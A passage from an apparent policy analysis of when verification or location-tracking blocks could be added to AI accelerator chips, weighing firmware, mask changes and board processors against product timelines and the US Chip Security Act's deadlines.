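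Other companies work to similar schedules. AMD has announced its MI500 series for 2027. In September 2025, Huawei announced the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the Ascend 970 for late 2028. Google has recently released a new generation of TPU accelerators about once a year, but it gives less notice of launch dates. A US rule could cover AMD and Google, while a block in Huawei's chips would need China's agreement.

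### New names on old dies

A new product gives a chipmaker a new chance to add the block only if it has new masks. Nvidia's H200, for example, combined the same GPU die as the H100 with more and faster memory. If Nvidia had not added the block before the H100's tapeout, it could have put it in the H200 only by paying for a respin. Huawei likewise planned two products, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, around one die.

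SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Nvidia's B300 used a newly taped-out die, although it was named like a small update to the B200. In principle, Nvidia could have added a verification block in that tapeout, partway through the Blackwell generation.

If the reported two-die version of Rubin Ultra uses the same GPU die as Rubin, it offers no new chance to add the block before manufacture. If it has its own die, that die has its own design freeze date, but for a 2027 product that date has probably passed.

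### The calendar for a decision on 1 January 2027

Suppose Nvidia, or a government with authority over it, decides on 1 January 2027 that future chips should carry a verification block. For each product,

latest entry date = production start − lead time of the route.

"Production start" here means the first shipments of finished chips. The calculation assumes that Vera Rubin started shipping on 1 October 2026 and that Rubin Ultra, Feynman and Feynman's successor follow on the same day in 2027, 2028 and 2029. It also assumes that the successor has a new die.

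The lead times are as follows.

- **Firmware: 6 months.** This is Petrie's estimate for a robust version.
- **Metal-only change: 6 months.** This is near the upper end of the earlier range for a respin with held wafers. It assumes a finished block and enough spare cells.
- **Change order before tapeout: 18 months.** This allows 4 months to fit a finished block into the design and 14 months from tapeout to shipment.
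- **New block in the RTL: 24 months.** The informal estimate gives this as a minimum.

| Route | Latest entry for Rubin Ultra | For Feynman | For Feynman's successor | First eligible product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | April 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 | Chips already in use, from July 2027 |
| Metal-only change | April 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 | Vera Rubin chips shipped from July 2027 |
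| Change order | April 2026 (missed) | April 2027 | April 2028 | Feynman |
| New block | October 2025 (missed) | October 2026 (missed) | October 2027 | Feynman's successor |

The dates for firmware and metal-only changes are fairly secure, but a metal-only change also depends on Nvidia having left enough spare cells in Rubin, and it has not disclosed how many there are. If nobody has finished the block and the work takes six months longer, the first chips with it would ship in January 2028, three months into Rubin Ultra's run.

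The results for Feynman are much less certain. A change order meets the date with three months to spare and a new block misses it by three months, but the real freeze date could easily differ from the assumed one by more than that. The next table shows the results with Feynman's freeze and tapeout moved six months earlier or later and the launch kept in October 2028.

| Route into Feynman | Design closes 6 months earlier | As assumed | 6 months later |
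|---|---|---|---|
| Change order | October 2026 (missed) | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| New block | April 2026 (missed) | October 2026 (missed) | April 2027 |

If the decision comes on 1 January 2027, Feynman could be open to both routes, to a change order alone, or to neither, and only Nvidia knows which. A government that wants a block in Feynman should therefore ask Nvidia for the freeze date before it writes the rule.

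A delay to Feynman's launch would help only if the design were still open to changes. Packaging or rack problems could delay the launch by a year without moving the design freeze. A late request for a new function could also cause the delay, as Microsoft's experience with Braga suggests.

Nvidia could also add the block to Feynman in two steps. It could first use a change order, by April 2027, to add a reserved gate-array area and a connection point. Engineers would then have until April 2028 to finish the block and add it through new metal masks in time for launch.

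A change order for Huawei's Ascend 970 with the same lead time would have to start by about mid-2027. This is close to the date for Nvidia's Feynman, so the United States and China would have only a few months to agree on a block for both companies' 2028 chips.

### How many chips a late change would miss

A metal-only change on 1 July 2027 would come nine months after the first Vera Rubin shipments. If Nvidia makes the chip for 24 months at a constant rate, the share without the block is

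9 / 24 = 37.5%.

Output usually grows after a launch, so the real share should be lower. If output doubles every year, the share missed by a change in month t of a 24-month run is

(2^(t/12) − 1) / (2² − 1).

For a change in month 9, this gives 23%. Doubling is a reasonable assumption for now because Nvidia reported data-centre revenue 110% higher than a year earlier, although revenue also reflects prices and sales of networking equipment.

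| Month of the change | Share missed at constant output | Share missed if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 6 | 25% | 14% |
| 9 | 37.5% | 23% |
| 12 | 50% | 33% |
| 18 | 75% | 61% |

A change in the middle of the production run would still cover half to two-thirds of the chips, so a late stepping is worth considering even when the launch version has no block. But buyers who want to avoid the block would have a reason to order early, which would raise the share of chips without it.

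Chips from earlier generations stay in use, so coverage of the whole fleet has to be calculated separately. Suppose the total computing power in use doubles every year and every chip sold after a certain date carries the block. After n years, the share of computing power without it is 1/2ⁿ. The table shows the result on 1 October 2030.

| First chips with the block | Computing power without it in October 2030 |
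|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, July 2027 | 11% |
| Feynman, October 2028 | 25% |
| Feynman's successor, October 2029 | 50% |

These figures are optimistic because Nvidia would probably keep selling some older models without the block. They also treat all computing power alike, even though a secret project needs only a small part of it, perhaps one percent of a very large fleet.

Petrie and Aarne put the time for older chips to lose their usefulness at 2.7–3.9 years. If that period began at Feynman's launch, it would end between mid-2031 and autumn 2032. Until then, a regulator would need another way to check chips without the block, such as firmware or inspections.

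The first effect on AI models would also come later than the first shipment. The informal estimate is a gap of about a year between the release of Blackwell chips and the first models trained on them. With the same lag, the first models trained on Feynman would appear in late 2029.

### A separate processor on the board

A separate processor on the circuit board needs no change to the accelerator's masks. If the work takes a few months, a company that started in January 2027 could add a simple microcontroller to later Vera Rubin boards and to all Rubin Ultra boards. Changes that need different memory would be harder to schedule, because memory is in short supply.

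One proposal would have this processor hash every set of model weights the server sends to the AI chip. A company that only serves finished models loads the same few sets repeatedly. Training changes the weights at every step, so a very large number of different hashes would suggest training.

The weakness is that a chip can update its weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU die, without sending them across the board. A processor that monitors only the link to the server would receive weights when the server loads or saves a model, and a company could make those transfers rare. Moving the processor to the network card, which Petrie and Aarne consider a strong candidate, would help.

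Scher and Thiergart discuss a simpler method, which is to limit network traffic. An inspector could let a group of chips, say 128, communicate quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside the group. Serving a model needs little outside bandwidth because text is compact. Training across many groups needs more because the groups must exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights.

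For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes of gradient for each, one full gradient exchange would be 2 terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The same link could easily carry 100,000 tokens of text per second, which need only about 3 megabits per second at four bytes each. Training methods that compress the gradients or exchange them less often would weaken the limit, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

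They think this would need only minor modifications to existing technology and would not require inspectors to read any code. The inspectors would still need physical access to the data centre, and would have to keep monitoring it.

A board processor is also easier to remove than a circuit on the die. Firmware on the accelerator could refuse to start without a signed message from the board processor, but the scheme would then be only as secure as that firmware and the processor's private key. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the key as the main security problem for remote location checks.

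Their more secure design is a version of the guarantee processor described earlier, which could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and restrict its links to other chips. If work began in January 2027 and took just under two years, the processor would be ready in late 2028, close to Feynman's assumed launch. It could monitor less of the chip's activity than a block connected directly to the matrix units. Unlike a change to Feynman, it could also cover Rubin and Blackwell chips, though retrofitting them would require opening a great many servers.

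The board therefore looks like the best hardware route for anyone deciding at the start of 2027 who needs wide coverage before 2030. A block on the die makes more sense as a stronger layer added later.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require exporters to protect advanced AI chips against diversion to countries such as China. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, but supporters were trying to include it in the annual defence bill.

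The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimates that the extra work for the export-control agency would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees and $12 million through 2031. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act and two other chip bills. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

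The deadlines have lengthened since the bill's introduction in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) moved the deadline for the first requirement from 180 days after enactment to one year. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's version of March 2026 also doubled the deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms, from one year to two. Rehman objects that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

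In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a similar text for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The table shows the deadlines that would apply if the Act became law on 1 January 2027. The final text may differ.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reports on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 28 September 2027 |
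| Final rule, and first mechanisms required on exports | One year | 1 January 2028 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 1 January 2029 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce requires them | Two years after the assessment | 1 January 2031 |

Under the assumptions above, a metal-only change takes six months, so a manufacturer would have to start by 1 July 2027 to meet the first requirement. Commerce's report is not due until after that date. A manufacturer that waited for the proposed rules would have about three months, which is enough time to adapt a location check that already works but not to make a change that needs new masks.

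The amendment also favors methods that don't need new hardware. It calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Exporters could comply through inspections at the customer's site, a trusted company's statements that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks run by software or firmware. The amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. Commerce might still choose stronger measures under its other powers.

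Companies would therefore have to meet the first deadline with firmware, ordinary software or inspections. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already supplies much of what a software check would need.

The deadline for stronger mechanisms leaves more time, but possibly not enough for a new block. It needs at least 24 months, and Commerce could allow up to 24 months after its assessment, which would put the deadline in January 2031. If new dies launch each October, the last one before the deadline would ship in October 2030, and manufacturers would need to include the block in its plans by October 2028. Commerce would finish its assessment three months after that, so manufacturers would have to start work before then.

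### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account in November. He said in an interview in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

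Foster supports the bill, so this recollection of a private conversation would be thin evidence by itself, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's plan to require Fleet Intelligence overseas also suggests that basic tracking is feasible.

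The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "feasible". Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, which the Action Fund calls a Catch-22 because the same groups oppose deploying it. Making a GPU respond to a location request is easy, but making the response reliable against a hostile owner is harder. The association's doubts are reasonable if "feasible" means resistant to a determined state, but the bill's first deadline requires much less, and even periodic inspections would meet it.

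Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have its licence checked before it could connect. The chip would have to block unlicensed use, which goes beyond tracking. Petrie's firmware licensing could do this, even on some chips already sold. If Congress wanted the licence check in dedicated circuits and passed the bill in late 2027, Nvidia would probably have taped out Feynman already. Nvidia could still add a few blocks with a metal-only change if it had reserved space for them. Otherwise, the check would have to wait for Feynman's successor.
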